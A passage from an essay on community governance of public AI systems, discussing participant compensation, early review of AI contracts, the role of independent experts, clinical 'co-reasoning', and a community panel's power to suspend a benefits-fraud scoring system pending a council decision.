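Participation takes time. If each of the 409 residents attended one two-and-a-half-hour meeting, they gave Austin about 1,000 hours in total. The city's notice offered free admission and did not mention payment, though consultants would normally charge for such advice. The people most affected by a benefits system often have little money or spare time. Paying participants and providing childcare would help, but people who depend on an agency for payment might be less willing to criticise it.

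Participants also need to know whether their time will make a difference. In September 2025, the Austin Technology Commission asked the city council to require public notice, review by the relevant commissions and community engagement before it considered contracts for AI or surveillance. Residents have a better chance of influencing a contract at an early meeting than at one held after the city has signed it. The agency could then publish each recommendation with its decision and reasons, so that participants could see whether they had changed anything.

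Technical knowledge is a harder problem. Rahwan discusses the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that nobody can be well informed about every area of policy. Lippmann thought the public should check the use of power with the help of experts who disagree with each other and explain their views plainly. Rahwan accepts much of this but adds that experts alone cannot dictate a society's values. In the benefits office, a statistician could calculate the effects of a higher threshold, but not whether the trade-off is a good one.

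Styles and colleagues say that technical expertise is insufficient on its own, though they do not oppose it, and they propose forums that bring engineers and residents together. It still matters who employs the experts. An "AI 101" lesson can explain how a model works, but if the organisation that wants to use the system also chooses the teachers and the examples, residents may learn only about the problems it already recognises. A community panel would be better placed to disagree if it could hire its own analyst and see the system's test results.

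### The power to suspend a system

In a *Lancet* article whose summary Pakenham-Walsh circulated to a global health network, Abulibdeh and colleagues propose sharing authority in medicine through "co-reasoning", in which AI is one contributor to a clinical discussion, and through community-owned governance with the authority to suspend harmful systems. They also propose moving liability to institutions.

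In co-reasoning, a doctor, a nurse and a patient might discuss a treatment together, with the AI's recommendation as one opinion among several. The patient could then mention something missing from the record, which a doctor working alone to approve the AI's output might never hear. The radiologists' joint discussions in the ScreenTrustCAD study are a partial precedent, although the patients took no part.

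The AI's output may still dominate the discussion if people think it is more accurate than they are, so it would probably help to hear from everyone else before showing it. Discussion also takes time, so the overstretched clinicians in poorer countries whom Abulibdeh and colleagues describe would have to save co-reasoning for serious or disputed cases.

A community-owned body would have a different job, because it could act on a pattern across many patients or claimants. It could also suspend the system, a power that residents did not get from Communities in the Loop. But suspending a system can cause harm as well as prevent it. If a screening programme used AI as successfully as the Swedish trial did, suspending it over an unfounded complaint could delay some women's diagnoses.

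The benefits office faces a milder version of this choice. In the earlier comparison with random checks, dropping the system would save 60 honest claimants from losing their payments but let through 280 more improper claims. A panel of claimants might give more weight to the 60 claimants, and the finance ministry to the 280 improper claims. Neither body is neutral, which is a reason to separate the power to pause a system from the power to abolish it.

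For example, the panel could bar the office for 30 days from stopping payments because of a flag. The system would keep scoring claims, and an independent analyst would use the scores to compare error rates between groups. The elected council would then decide whether to change, restore or end the system. If it restored the system against the panel's advice, it would have to publish its reasons. Claimants would not have the final say, but the office could no longer keep stopping their payments while it decided whether to believe them.
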